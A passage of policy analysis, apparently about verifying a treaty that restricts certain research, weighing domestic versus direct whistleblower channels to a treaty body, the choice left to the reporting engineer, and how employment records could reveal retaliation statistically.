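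Insiders would probably use a direct channel less than a domestic one, because contacting foreigners is frightening even when it is legal. Suppose ten people would report at home but only two would report to the treaty body. If the treaty body lost none of the direct reports, it would receive more through the domestic channel only if the domestic office forwarded more than a fifth of its reports. Automatically copying reports to the treaty body could easily exceed that share for unauthorised violations, which is another reason to prefer it for them.

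The engineer doesn't know which kind of violation she has seen, so a treaty that offers only one channel forces her to guess. If she can choose between an automatic copy and direct access, she can use the domestic system when she is fairly sure the company acted alone and wait for her next visit when she isn't. The choice would have to be hers alone, because a rule that made her try the domestic office first would give her name to the ministry in the cases where that does the most harm.

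To notice retaliation against someone who reports a violation, somebody abroad has to know who she is, which conflicts with keeping her anonymous. Routine visits would help, because the treaty body would see her every few months and could ask where she was if she stopped coming. Article IX of the MIRI draft might also help. It lets the treaty body monitor whether people who have worked on or near restricted research are still employed, in order to catch them doing it in secret. The website's version also covers their whereabouts. These records would show who had lost a job, but they might not include a network engineer, and a government might fairly object to foreigners tracking its scientists.

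With such records, the treaty body could look for a pattern of retaliation without having to prove why any one person was dismissed. If 5 per cent of comparable staff lose their jobs in a year, and four of the ten people who reported from one country lose theirs, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in a thousand. The comparison could mislead, since people already in trouble at work may be more likely to report. It would also need at least a handful of signed reports from the same country, and there may never be that many if retaliation deters people from reporting.
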